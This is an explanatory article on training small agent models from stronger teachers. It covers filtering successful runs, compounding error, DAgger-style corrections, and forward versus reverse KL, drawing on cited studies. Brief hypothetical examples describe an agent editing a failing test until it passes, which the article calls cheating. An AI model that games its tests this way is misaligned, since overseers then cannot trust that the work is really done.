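# Stronger reasoning models as teachers for weaker agents: demonstrations, the upper-bound assumption and its limits

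## What does it mean to treat a stronger model as a teacher and an upper bound?

Developers often build AI agents by training a weaker language model on the work of a stronger one. An agent is a language model that works on a task over many turns. It issues an action, such as a shell command or a web search, reads the result, and then chooses its next action. Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. They usually assume that what the teacher does is right and that the student can't score higher than the teacher. A teacher that fit this description would be an upper-bound oracle. Researchers often make this assumption without arguing for it, when they choose training data or label a line in a chart, and it combines claims that can be false independently of each other.

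### A repair from start to finish

*A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small software maintenance task as its running example. A program's tests fail after a new release of a third-party library it depends on. An agent has to make the program work with the new release without changing what the program does.

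A language model only produces text, so it cannot read or change files itself. The software around it, called the harness, puts the task into the model's input, runs the command the model writes, and adds the output to the input for the next turn. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines an agent for students as a language model plus a harness. *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*, a minimal harness for programming tasks, runs each command as a separate process and keeps no shell session open between commands. The instructions can also be short. In *Socratic-SWE* (2026), a paper on self-improving coding agents, they amount to inspecting the repository, reproducing the problem, changing only the source files that need it, running the visible tests, and finishing. The benchmark also has hidden tests, which the agent never sees.

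In the example of Luo and colleagues, the run then goes like this:

1. The agent runs the test suite and traces the failure to a function that the new release removed.
2. It replaces that function with its apparent successor everywhere in the program.
3. A targeted test passes, but the full suite exposes a new failure, which the broad replacement caused.
4. The agent undoes the replacement.
5. It adds a small wrapper that supports the new release and leaves the program's existing behaviour alone.
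6. It runs the targeted test and the full suite again, and both pass.

A trajectory is the full record of such an attempt, including the reasoning (where visible), the commands and their outputs. In mini-swe-agent, it is just the list of messages that the harness passed to the model, which makes it convenient for training.

The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses its next action given what it has seen. For a language model, this rule consists of probabilities, written π(a | h), of taking each action a after the history h (the task plus every earlier action and output). When the full suite fails at step 3, the policy might give 0.6 to undoing the replacement, 0.3 to patching the one place that broke, and 0.1 to everything else, including rewriting the test until it passes. Another run of the same agent could therefore go differently from that point on. Training a student means changing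 these probabilities. They also depend on the harness. Luo and colleagues cite studies in which an agent's behaviour changed substantially with the harness while the model stayed the same, so strictly speaking a policy belongs to the model and harness together.

### Why use a teacher?

Suppose the agent in the library repair runs on a large, expensive model, and a developer wants a small model to do the same kind of work. The developer can collect the large model's successful trajectories and train the small model to produce the same actions after the same histories. The large model is the teacher, and each trajectory is a demonstration. This process is usually called distillation.

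One reason to train a student model is to save money, since an agent calls its model at every step and small charges add up over a task. *Training the Orchestrator* (Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that turns plain-language requests into formal plans and repairs them until a checker accepts the result. At each step, a model picks which of 21 repair routines to run next. Making these choices cost about $0.18 per task with the teacher, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and $0.004 with the student, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters running on a local graphics card.

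Another reason is that companies sell many of their strongest models through an interface that returns text, and keep the parameters to themselves. Training on that text transfers some of the stronger model's ability to a model that the developer can run and modify. The text may be incomplete, though. One of the teachers in *CoT-Proxy* (2026), a paper on distilling long agent tasks, is an OpenAI model whose interface returns only summaries of its reasoning, and the method puts those summaries into the student's training text in place of the reasoning.

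Teachers also prepare students for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned high rewards. A model that rarely succeeds earns almost no reward to learn from, so developers often train it on a teacher's trajectories first. *Orchard* (2026), an open framework for training agents, does this with a web-browsing agent of 4 billion parameters. This agent had higher success rates and steadier gains in reward throughout training than one that started reinforcement learning from the base model.

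### Where the idea comes from

Distillation is older than language-model agents. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) introduced the name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, crediting Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier version of the method. To transfer what a large, slow network had learned into a small one that could serve many users, they trained the small network on the large network's probabilities for all the answers, rather than only on the right answers. A good image classifier gives a photograph of a BMW a tiny probability of showing a garbage truck, but a much larger one than of showing a carrot, and these ratios carry information about how the network generalises. Since very small probabilities hardly affect training, Hinton and colleagues flattened them first. If the network gives answer i a raw score zᵢ, its probability is exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T), and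 raising the "temperature" T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. With the large network's flattened probabilities as extra targets, the smaller one made 74 errors, slightly more than its teacher.

Researchers later applied the method to agents. *FireAct* (Chen, Shu and colleagues, 2023) cites a preliminary 2022 experiment in which Yao and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller version of Google's PaLM to reason and act as a larger one did. In October 2023 two groups took the idea further, with OpenAI's GPT-4 as the teacher. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 answer questions with the help of Google search and kept 500 successful trajectories. They trained Llama-2-7B, a small open model, on these trajectories and tested it on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several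 facts. Its share of exactly right answers rose from 14.8% to 26.2%. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *AgentTuning*, covered six kinds of task, from online shopping to database queries. They started with 35,341 instructions, ended up with 1,866 trajectories, and trained a 70-billion-parameter model that was comparable to GPT-3.5 on agent tasks outside its training data. All of these models are long obsolete, but the first stage of Orchard's training uses the same method with newer ones.

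### Four jobs for one teacher

When the teacher demonstrates, it solves the task by itself, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then raises the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's text. Command outputs normally serve as context, not as training targets, so in the library repair the student would learn to write the command that runs the tests but not to predict what the tests print. The method needs only the teacher's text, so the teacher can be a closed model.

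A teacher can also train the student by scoring the student's own text, a method called on-policy distillation (OPD). Suppose the student, while attempting the repair, starts to write the command that replaces the function everywhere. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in that command, the teacher supplies the probabilities it would have assigned at that point, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. A common measure of the gap is KL divergence, which quantifies how far one probability distribution is from another. OPD gives the student feedback on every token it writes, whereas a test suite gives one result for the whole attempt. However, it requires the teacher's probabilities, which closed models generally do not expose.

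In correction, by contrast, the teacher writes something new. The student has made its broad replacement, the full test suite has failed, and the student is about to edit the test. The teacher supplies the action it would take here, perhaps the command that undoes the replacement, and the student trains on that. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a paper on web agents, traces this method to DAgger, an imitation-learning algorithm from 2011, and also describes a variant in which the teacher takes over in the middle of the student's run. Corrections are text, so a closed model can also provide them.

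Finally, the teacher can serve as a standard for comparison, which requires no training. The simplest way is to draw the teacher's score as a line on a chart of students' results. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) does this with the score each teacher gets when given a few worked examples, and labels it "Teacher Ceiling". A more elaborate method is to collect the teacher's trajectories as a reference set and judge other agents by how closely their runs resemble those trajectories.

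The same model often has several of these roles in one study. Mangannavar and colleagues used GPT-5-mini both as the source of demonstrations and as the baseline that their student had to beat.

### Three claims inside the upper-bound assumption

Treating a teacher as an upper-bound oracle means accepting three claims, which are easy to confuse because they all sound like ways of calling the teacher good.

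The copying claim is that the student should copy what the teacher did on a solved task. Mangannavar and colleagues state it outright. They describe every accepted trajectory as a sequence of "demonstrably correct" decisions because an external checker certified that each of their training runs ended in a valid plan. They count a decision as correct if its run reached a valid plan. By that standard, the broad replacement in the library repair was also correct, because its run passed the full test suite. An outcome filter, which checks only the final result, would keep it. Copying it can still be useful, since a mistake together with its correction can show a student how to recover, as Luo and colleagues point out. But there is also a case for cutting it, and Mangannavar and colleagues themselves used another model to discard runs with a valid final plan but noisy intermediate steps.

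Scoring relies on an assumption similar to the one behind copying, that the teacher's preferences are worth following on text the student wrote. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026), which combines rewards with a teacher's scores, makes this assumption explicit for problems the student already solves. It assumes the teacher is competent on those problems too, on the grounds that a teacher is generally expected to be stronger than its student.

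The better-teacher claim is that, of two possible teachers, the one that solves more tasks will produce the better student. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) calls this a "natural hypothesis" because a model with a higher success rate should generate more accurate and more efficient runs. Van Duijn and colleagues call it the "intuitive assumption" in distillation. Both works question the claim, but it is appealing because a developer who believes it can pick a teacher from a leaderboard alone.

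The ceiling claim holds that a student cannot do better than its teacher. The chart label "Teacher Ceiling" suggests this, and *Solving Without Stopping* (2026), a study of on-policy distillation in small models, also describes the teacher's performance as a ceiling on what distillation achieves. The claim is ambiguous because a teacher has more than one score. One teacher in that study solved 59.5% of problems on an average single attempt, but 86.9% at least once over repeated attempts. Scores also vary with prompting. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 37.2% on HotpotQA when it answered directly, 42.0% when it reasoned and searched, and 45.0% when it reasoned without searching. GPT-3.5 scored 39.2% after training on GPT-4's trajectories. Whether that student passed its teacher depends on which of GPT-4's three scores is the ceiling. The fairest is probably 42.0%, since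 the student had learned from runs of that kind, and by that measure it fell short.

None of the three claims implies another. Suppose a weaker teacher solves 60 of 100 repair tasks and a stronger one solves 80. A developer trains one copy of the same student on each teacher's passing runs and gives both copies the same 100 tasks. With invented but possible results, any one of the claims can be the only true one:

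| What happens | Tasks solved after learning from the weaker teacher (60) | Tasks solved after learning from the stronger teacher (80) | Only true claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step in the runs is sound. The weaker teacher shows several methods, the stronger one always the same method, which the student cannot carry off as reliably. | 70 | 55 | Copying |
| All runs contain a needless broad edit that the teacher later undoes. Both students copy it, which wastes time but does no harm. | 70 | 85 | Better teacher |
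| All runs contain the needless edit, and the stronger teacher makes it more often. The students copy it but frequently fail to undo it. | 50 | 40 | Ceiling |

In the first two rows, a student can outperform its teacher because it was trained only on runs that passed, not on the teacher's failures.

A teacher can limit what a student learns without setting a ceiling on its score. On PlanBench, a set of planning problems, Mangannavar and colleagues' student succeeded on 94.9% of tasks and its teacher, GPT-5-mini, on 91.6%, though three hand-written rules helped the student with the easy decisions. Mangannavar and colleagues still list the teacher as a limit on their method, because the student could learn only the kinds of strategy that GPT-5-mini had already shown.

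## How are a teacher's successful runs turned into training data?

To train a student on a teacher's runs, a developer has to find tasks for the teacher, decide which runs to keep, and rewrite those runs as text for the student. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) gives counts for these steps. Its agent tests scientific hypotheses. Given a question and a dataset, the agent chooses a statistical test, runs it in the programming language R, reports a p-value (how likely data at least this extreme would be if there were no effect), and decides whether to reject the hypothesis of no effect. The teacher is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the students are Qwen2.5-Coder models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

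### Choosing tasks

Nobody can read thousands of trajectories closely, so the developer needs tasks whose results a program can check. In the library repair, the test suite checks the result. Statistics has few such tasks ready-made, because papers report only selected results and public datasets need cleaning. Miao and colleagues therefore generated 8,642 artificial tasks. For each of 27 statistical methods, Sonnet 4.6 drafted a script to simulate suitable data, and the researchers corrected the script. Each script generates a dataset, runs the appropriate test on it, and stores the p-value and the decision in a hidden answer key.

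In one task, the agent has to use data from 200 requests to find out whether two groups of servers differ in response time. Some requests are very slow, which distorts averages, so the answer key uses the Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks and gives p = 0.018. Welch's t-test, which compares averages, gives p = 0.07 and does not detect the difference at the usual threshold of 0.05.

The answer key records the result of running the right test on the dataset, not whether the simulation contained an effect. This is sensible because a sound analysis of a small sample can miss a real effect.

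### Filtering and cleaning the runs

The teacher then attempts the tasks, often several times each, because it may succeed after failing once. An outcome filter removes the failed attempts.

Miao and colleagues collected 4,611 trajectories. In each, Sonnet 4.6 looked over the data, examined distributions and missing values, checked the assumptions of a candidate test, ran the analysis and drew a conclusion. A trajectory passed if its turns were well formed, its conclusion was readable and its decision matched the answer key. Because a guess would get a two-way decision right about half the time, any p-value the teacher reported also had to fall on the same side of 0.05 as the key's and within a factor of ten of it. In total, 3,851 trajectories (83.5%) passed. The filter did not compare methods, so a run that used an unsuitable test could pass if its numbers were close enough.

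Miao and colleagues also removed leaked answers and metadata meant only for the teacher. Suppose the teacher's prompt in the library repair had named the function that the new release removed. The teacher would have opened the right file without diagnosing the problem, and the run would have passed the tests. A student trained on that run would learn to open a file without the information needed to identify it.

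Even a clean run contains material of little use to the student. Luo and colleagues divide the trace of the library repair into incidental residue, details of one repository, and reusable patterns such as undoing a bad change and testing again. They suggest extracting the reusable patterns, whereas ordinary fine-tuning trains on the details and the patterns together. With enough varied tasks, the patterns should recur more often than the details.

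### The training loss

The developer next puts each trajectory into the format that the student's harness expects. Miao and colleagues used the same tags for reasoning, code, output and final answer that the student would meet later in its own environment. Training then minimises the following loss:

L(θ) = −(1/M) Σᵢ Σₜ mᵢₜ log π(yᵢₜ | hᵢₜ; θ)

- θ stands for the student's parameters, which training adjusts.
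- i runs over the trajectories and t over the tokens in each one.
- yᵢₜ is token t of trajectory i.
- hᵢₜ is the history at that point: the task and every earlier token, including command outputs.
- π(yᵢₜ | hᵢₜ; θ) is the probability that the student gives to that token.
- mᵢₜ is the mask. It is 1 for tokens that the teacher wrote and 0 for the prompt and the observations.
- M is the total number of tokens with mask 1.

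This loss is the cross-entropy between the teacher's text and the student's predictions. If the teacher wrote two tokens and the student gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the loss is −(ln 0.5 + ln 0.25)/2, or about 1.04. Raising the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.5 lowers the loss to about 0.46. The mask keeps command outputs out of the sum, but they stay in the history, so the student still learns to choose actions in response to them.

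The formula doesn't measure whether an action was good. The check affects training only by deciding which trajectories enter the sum, and every teacher token in those trajectories has the same weight. In the library repair, the tokens of the broad replacement count as much as those of the wrapper that fixed the problem. Longer runs also count for more, so a trajectory with 4,000 teacher tokens has ten times the weight of one with 400.

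### When a validator replaces the answer key

Miao and colleagues acknowledge that several statistical tests can be defensible for the same question, yet a run that used a different test from the answer key may fail the filter because its p-value is too far from the key's.

Mangannavar and colleagues trained a student to choose repair routines for a planning system. They kept a run only if its final plan passed an external validator, which accepts any plan whose steps lead from the starting state to the goal and so needs no answer key. This is a stricter test than matching a p-value, but the validator checks the plan against the formal problem that the system wrote, which may misstate the user's request.

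GPT-5-mini produced only about 200 certified runs across 11 planning domains. Mangannavar and colleagues reworded the requests and renamed the objects to get about 5,000 variants, and a model acting as judge cut these to about 2,000. They then removed every decision that a fixed rule could make, which left 12,000 to 15,000 pairs of a situation and a chosen routine. Each routine has a number that fits in one token, so the mask is 1 for a single token per example. The student learns the teacher's choices but not its reasoning. All the examples descend from about 200 sequences of decisions, so they are less varied than the same number of independent examples would be.

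### Long reasoning as teaching material

Most developers want the student to learn the reasoning too. The Chinese company DeepSeek did much to make long reasoning traces common as training data. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) first trained a large model by reinforcement learning on maths, coding and logic problems. They rewarded correct answers in the right format and put no constraints on the content of the reasoning. During training, the model began to write longer responses in which it checked its work and tried other approaches. Words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a maths competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

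The reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so Guo and colleagues started again, training first on a few thousand readable examples and then with more reinforcement learning. They sampled several responses per problem from the resulting checkpoint and kept the correct ones. When simple rules could not check an answer, they used another model to compare it with a reference. They also dropped responses whose reasoning mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning samples, and they added about 200,000 samples on writing, translation and other subjects. The maths samples averaged about 6,100 tokens each.

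Guo and colleagues trained six open models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on this collection using only supervised fine-tuning. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, while the same base model reached 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without a teacher. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the student scored 57.2% and the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 40.2%. Creating DeepSeek's fine-tuning data took about 5,000 GPU-hours, or $10,000 at the rental price Guo and colleagues assume. The reinforcement learning run that first produced the long reasoning cost about $202,000 at the same price. A small developer could skip that run and still get most of the benefit, especially since DeepSeek released the teacher openly and anyone could use it to generate more traces.

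These traces did not teach the students to act, because most samples were a single question and answer, and DeepSeek-R1 itself could not use tools such as search engines or calculators. Later work extended the method to tool use and multi-turn tasks. According to Luo and colleagues, researchers now also store a teacher's knowledge outside the student's parameters, for example as written skills that the student can look up or as recovery procedures in its harness.

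Guo and colleagues left out reinforcement learning after distillation, though they expected it to help considerably. Miao and colleagues added it. They tested their agents on P-Bench, a set of 425 tasks mostly from published research, and counted an answer as right only if both the decision and the p-value were close to the original analysis. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter student on the 203 easier tasks:

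| Training | Right on an average attempt | Right at least once in three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 54.7% |
| Teacher's trajectories | 30.2% | 59.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 44.4% | 48.2% |
| Teacher's trajectories, then reinforcement learning | 65.7% | 74.9% |

The drop from 36.3% to 30.2% is about as large as the variation between runs, so the trajectories may have done no harm. But alone they did not make the student more reliable. Miao and colleagues think the trajectories broadened the range of solutions the student tried, and reinforcement learning could then favour the ones that worked. DeepSeek's students gained far more from fine-tuning alone, but they had about 200 times as many samples and a different kind of task, so we can't tell from the two studies which difference mattered.

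### Small agents that search and compute

In *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025) tested whether very small student models can learn to use tools. A small model that has learned only to reason in text must recall facts and do arithmetic without help, and it often makes mistakes. Kang and colleagues gave their students a Wikipedia search tool and a Python interpreter, with at most five steps per question. The teacher was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and the students were models from the same family with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The teacher attempted each of 3,000 questions once, 1,000 from HotpotQA and 2,000 from MATH, a collection of maths problems. Its correct runs, about 2,000 in total, became the training set.

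The teacher solved 71.1% of the harder MATH questions when it reasoned in text, but 58.4% when it worked as an agent with tools. Kang and colleagues noticed that in text it tended to begin with a plan for identifying what the problem required, whereas as an agent it often began by saying what it would calculate. They therefore had the teacher write the first step of a text solution, placed that step at the start of the agent's first thought, and let the agent continue. This "first-thought prefix" raised the teacher's score as an agent on these questions to 67.1%. The student learns from the resulting trajectories to begin this way, so it doesn't need the prefix at inference.

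Kang and colleagues also improved the students' actions at test time. The student proposes eight actions at each step, the harness discards those that fail to run, and the student takes an action that gave the most common result among the rest. The table gives average scores over eight tasks, four on factual questions and four on maths. Six of the eight came from outside the training data. The comparison group learned from the same teacher's text reasoning, without tools.

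| Model | Text reasoning | Agent | Agent with prefix | Agent with prefix and voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 13.6 | 19.2 | 19.9 | 21.9 |
| 1.5 billion | 21.2 | 28.0 | 29.1 | 30.5 |
| 3 billion | 27.7 | 33.6 | 34.4 | 36.6 |
| 7 billion | 33.5 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.6 |
| Teacher, 32 billion | 39.5 | 46.0 | – | – |

With all the additions, each of the three smallest agents did at least as well as the text-trained student of the next size up. Voting explains part of this, because it gives the agents eight tries per step while the text-trained students answer once. Without voting, the smallest agent does slightly worse than the 1.5-billion-parameter text-trained student, but the other two still do better than the text-trained students one size up.

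Tools didn't help on every task. On MATH problems, the 3-billion-parameter student scored 61.8% after training on text, but 54.0% as an agent without the additions. Kang and colleagues suspect that Qwen's earlier training had already prepared it to solve such problems in text. The prefix also had a drawback, because students trained with it searched less and relied more on memory. On one question, a student trained with the prefix named Euclid as the founder of geometry without looking it up, while the student trained without it ran a search.

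### The tasks that disappear

An outcome filter changes the mix of tasks in the training set. A task that the teacher never solves contributes nothing. If the teacher solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With four attempts, this is 34% for p = 10% and 99.8% for p = 80%.

Suppose a developer has 300 tasks. The teacher solves 100 of them 80% of the time, another 100 of them 10% of the time, and the last 100 never. The expected training set then depends on the number of attempts and on how many passing runs the developer keeps:

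| Sampling | Runs from 80% tasks | Runs from 10% tasks | Runs from 0% tasks | Share from 10% tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 80 | 10 | 0 | 11% |
| Four attempts, keep every pass | 320 | 40 | 0 | 11% |
| Four attempts, keep one pass per task | 100 | 34 | 0 | 26% |
| Sixteen attempts, keep one pass per task | 100 | 81 | 0 | 45% |

If the developer keeps every passing run, extra attempts produce more data that is just as skewed towards easy tasks. Keeping one passing run per task reduces the skew, but getting each hard example takes many failed attempts. The last 100 tasks stay missing from the data however many attempts the teacher makes.

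Filtering reduced the share of harder questions in Kang and colleagues' data. They began with 1,000 harder and 1,000 easier MATH questions. Without the prefix, the teacher solved 58.4% of the harder ones and 78.4% of the easier ones, so about 584 and 784 runs passed the filter, and the share of harder questions fell from 50% to 43%. With the prefix, the harder share was about 45%. A better prompt for the teacher therefore recovered some of the hard examples that the filter would have removed.

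The checker can also exclude runs in which the teacher made good decisions. Mangannavar and colleagues' system relies on a conventional planning program to search for a plan. When that program runs out of time, they cannot tell whether no plan exists or the search was too short, so they discard the run.

Filtering also makes the teacher look more like an upper-bound oracle than it is, because the student sees only the runs that the filter accepted as successes. The student never sees an agent recognise that a task is beyond its ability and say so. It also sees few of the problems that made the teacher's other runs fail, though a weaker agent is likely to run into them more often.

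## Why do students go wrong in situations the teacher never met?

A student trained on a teacher's runs learns how to act after the histories in those runs. When it works alone, its own actions produce the histories. Suppose in the library repair the teacher always opened the right file, but the student opens one with a similar name and edits it. The edit stays in the student's input for the rest of the run. No demonstration contains that edit, so the training data doesn't show how to notice or undo it, and the student's next action is more likely to be wrong too. Researchers call the mismatch between the training histories and the student's own histories covariate shift, and the resulting buildup of mistakes compounding error.

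A student can reach histories the teacher never produced without making a mistake, simply by taking a different approach, as Lauffer points out in *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how far students' histories drift from the teacher's in programming agents. Their two students, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, had already trained on runs of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They collected 50 runs per model on 10 randomly chosen tasks and compared the histories by using an embedding model to turn each one into a list of numbers. The distance between the students' histories and the teacher's dipped until about turn 10, rose steeply until turn 30 and then kept rising. The distance between different samples of the teacher's own runs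 stayed low. These distances don't measure how much harm the differences do.

### How fast errors compound

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound that Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010. Let a run have T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, such as 1 when the agent is off course and 0 otherwise. J(π) is the student's expected total cost and J(π*) is the teacher's. Suppose that on histories from the teacher's runs, the student chooses a different action with average probability ε. Then:

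J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

The chance that the student has left the teacher's path by step t is at most the sum of the error rates up to that step. If the rate is ε at every step, this sum is tε. In the worst case, every step from the mistake onwards has a cost of 1. Adding tε over T steps gives T(T+1)ε/2, which is at most T²ε. Ross and colleagues point to problems in which the cost does grow with the square of T. The bound limits how much worse than its teacher the student can do, but it doesn't rule out the student doing better.

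A student might have a 1% chance of going wrong at each step of a 50-step run. If it never recovers, the chance that it is off course at step t is 1 − 0.99ᵗ, and adding these chances gives an average of about 10.9 steps off course. About 60% of runs contain no mistake, and the rest average about 28 steps off course. If the student recovers at once, each mistake affects only one step, so the average is 50 × 0.01 = 0.5. In a 100-step run, the average is about 37 steps off course if the student never recovers and 1 if it recovers at once.

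Recovery also determines how much a better training method can help. Ross and colleagues prove a second bound:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over right after it. It is small for a bad edit that version control can reverse, but it may be close to T for deleting the only copy of a file, which brings the bound back to T²ε. This bound also defines ε differently, as the student's error rate on its own histories. Training on demonstrations alone doesn't guarantee that this rate is low, so Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation), an algorithm to reduce it. Their guarantee for DAgger assumes plenty of data in each round and a strongly convex loss, but a neural network's loss is not strongly convex in its parameters.

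*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) covers the case where the student cannot match the teacher exactly. If recovering from a mistake takes k steps, the performance gap between student and teacher can grow as kTε with DAgger and can reach T²ε with imitation of fixed demonstrations. If recovery is impossible, the gap can reach T²ε with any method.

A later result weakens the case against fixed demonstrations. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analysed imitation with the log loss, the usual loss for fine-tuning language models. With n demonstrations and runs of length T, its bound on how far the student's total reward falls below the teacher's is proportional to T/n, compared with T²/n in the earlier analysis. If the range of the total reward doesn't grow with the length of the run, as with a single pass or fail at the end, the bound doesn't depend on T.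 In simulated walking and an Atari game, the gap between student and teacher did not grow with the length of the run.

These improved bounds assume that the teacher always takes the same action in the same situation, that the student uses the same parameters at every step, and that some setting of those parameters reproduces the teacher exactly. But language models usually sample their actions, and a small student probably can't reproduce a much larger teacher. For teachers that act randomly, Foster and colleagues show that quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case, although a condition similar to recoverability restores linear growth. So errors could compound severely in language-model agents, but the theory doesn't establish that they do, and how much this matters has to be measured in experiments.

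### Bringing the teacher into the student's runs

DAgger collects the teacher's answers for the histories that the student reaches:

1. Train the student on the teacher's runs.
2. Let the student attempt tasks, and record every history along the way.
3. Ask the teacher for the action it would take after each history.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier data, retrain the student, and return to step 2.

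In early rounds the teacher can also carry out some of the actions, because a poor student reaches many histories that a better one would avoid. Ross and colleagues tested the method on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros. Lauffer describes two practical drawbacks of using it for language models. The teacher has to process a separate history for every answer, which takes a lot of compute, and a test suite can't check a single action on its own.

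*Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SCoRe, a method that requires fewer answers from the teacher. The student finishes its attempt, and the teacher reads the whole run. If the answer is wrong, the teacher finds the earliest error and rewrites only that step. The student continues from there, and the teacher can correct it again if it makes another error. A run enters the training set only if the student eventually succeeds, which removes many bad corrections. In the library repair, the teacher would replace the broad edit with a narrow one and leave the rest to the student.

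The teacher was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and the student a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, with a search engine and a Python interpreter as tools. Over eight sets of maths and factual questions, the student averaged 43.0 when trained on full teacher runs and 46.1 when fine-tuned on corrected runs. Lyu and colleagues then added reinforcement learning, starting each attempt just before the student's original error and giving a partial reward for reproducing the teacher's correction. This raised the average to 52.3, slightly above the teacher's 51.1. Reinforcement learning contributed twice as much of the gain as the corrected runs did, so the final score can't be attributed to correction alone.

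Lyu and colleagues also derive a bound of Hε for SCoRe, where H is the number of steps. Their proof assumes that whenever the student chooses the teacher's action, its expected cost at that step is no higher than the teacher's. This ignores lasting damage, because an agent can choose the best available action and still suffer from an earlier mistake. After training, no one repairs the student's errors. Lyu and colleagues describe the bound as conditional on its assumptions and don't claim that SCoRe removes compounding error.

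In on-policy expert corrections, a method from Lauffer and colleagues, the student starts the task and the teacher takes over at a random turn, up to turn 30, and finishes it. The harness converts the earlier turns to the teacher's format without indicating that another model produced them. The student then trains only on the teacher's turns from runs whose final patch passes the tests.

Lauffer and colleagues tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues from GitHub. Their 32-billion-parameter student solved 31.2% after training on 2,000 demonstrations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Another 3,000 demonstrations raised this to 36.0%. Training on a mixture of 961 corrected runs and 961 demonstrations reached 39.0% with less data, and 961 corrected runs with 2,000 demonstrations reached 40.0%.

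Two choices about what to include in the training data mattered almost as much as the corrections. When the student also trained on its own turns from before the takeover, it scored 31.8%, losing nearly all of the gain. And although every run had passed its tests, about 3.6% contained loops, such as the same action three times in a row or 20 consecutive file reads. Keeping those runs lowered the score from 40.0% to 36.4%, which is good evidence against copying everything in a successful run.

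### Scoring every token the student writes

On-policy distillation (OPD), which *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) proposed, leaves the whole run to the student. The usual objective is to minimise the reverse KL divergence from the student to the teacher. If p(y) is the student's probability of producing a complete text y, and q(y) is the teacher's, then:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_y p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

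Nobody can add this up over all possible texts, but it splits into a term for each token. Both models write one token at a time, so p(y) is the product of the probabilities p(yₜ | hₜ), where hₜ is everything before token t, and likewise for q(y). The logarithm turns these products into sums:

log [p(y) / q(y)] = Σₜ log [p(yₜ | hₜ) / q(yₜ | hₜ)]

The next step is to average over texts that the student writes. After a given history hₜ, the student picks its next token with probabilities p(· | hₜ), so the average of the term for token t is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities. The objective is therefore:

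L = E_{y∼p} [ Σₜ KL( p(· | hₜ) ‖ q(· | hₜ) ) ]

An agent's run also contains command outputs. The environment returns a given output with the same probability whichever model wrote the command, so these probabilities cancel in the ratio, and the sum covers only the student's tokens.

The full calculation needs the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary. A version that takes less computation uses only the token the student wrote, with the loss log p(yₜ | hₜ) − log q(yₜ | hₜ). If the student gave that token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gave it 0.05, the loss is ln 12, or about 2.5. If the teacher gave it 0.9, the loss is about −0.4. This estimate is noisy but correct on average. In maths experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter student, Li, Zuo and colleagues found that the single-token loss worked about as well as comparing up to 64 tokens at each position (*Rethinking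 On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, 2026).

Forward KL swaps the two models:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ_y q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)]

Forward KL averages over the teacher's text. The log q(y) term doesn't depend on the student, so minimising forward KL is the same as raising the student's probability of the teacher's text, which is what supervised fine-tuning does. According to *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026), forward KL pushes the student to cover everything to which the teacher gives high probability, whereas reverse KL penalises the student for writing text to which the teacher gives low probability, but ignores good options that the student never tries.

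The difference matters when the student can't match the teacher exactly. Suppose that after the failed test suite the teacher would undo the broad replacement or patch the one broken place, with equal probability, and would almost never edit the test. Treating each action as a single choice, we can compare two imperfect students:

| | Undo | Patch | Edit the test | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
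| Teacher | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | – | – |
| Narrow student | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Broad student | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.78 |

Forward KL favours the broad student, which uses both good repairs but cheats by editing the test 30% of the time. Reverse KL favours the narrow student, which rarely cheats but almost never uses one of the good repairs. The narrow student is probably better for an agent that has to choose one action and accept the result, though it has less to fall back on if undoing the replacement fails.

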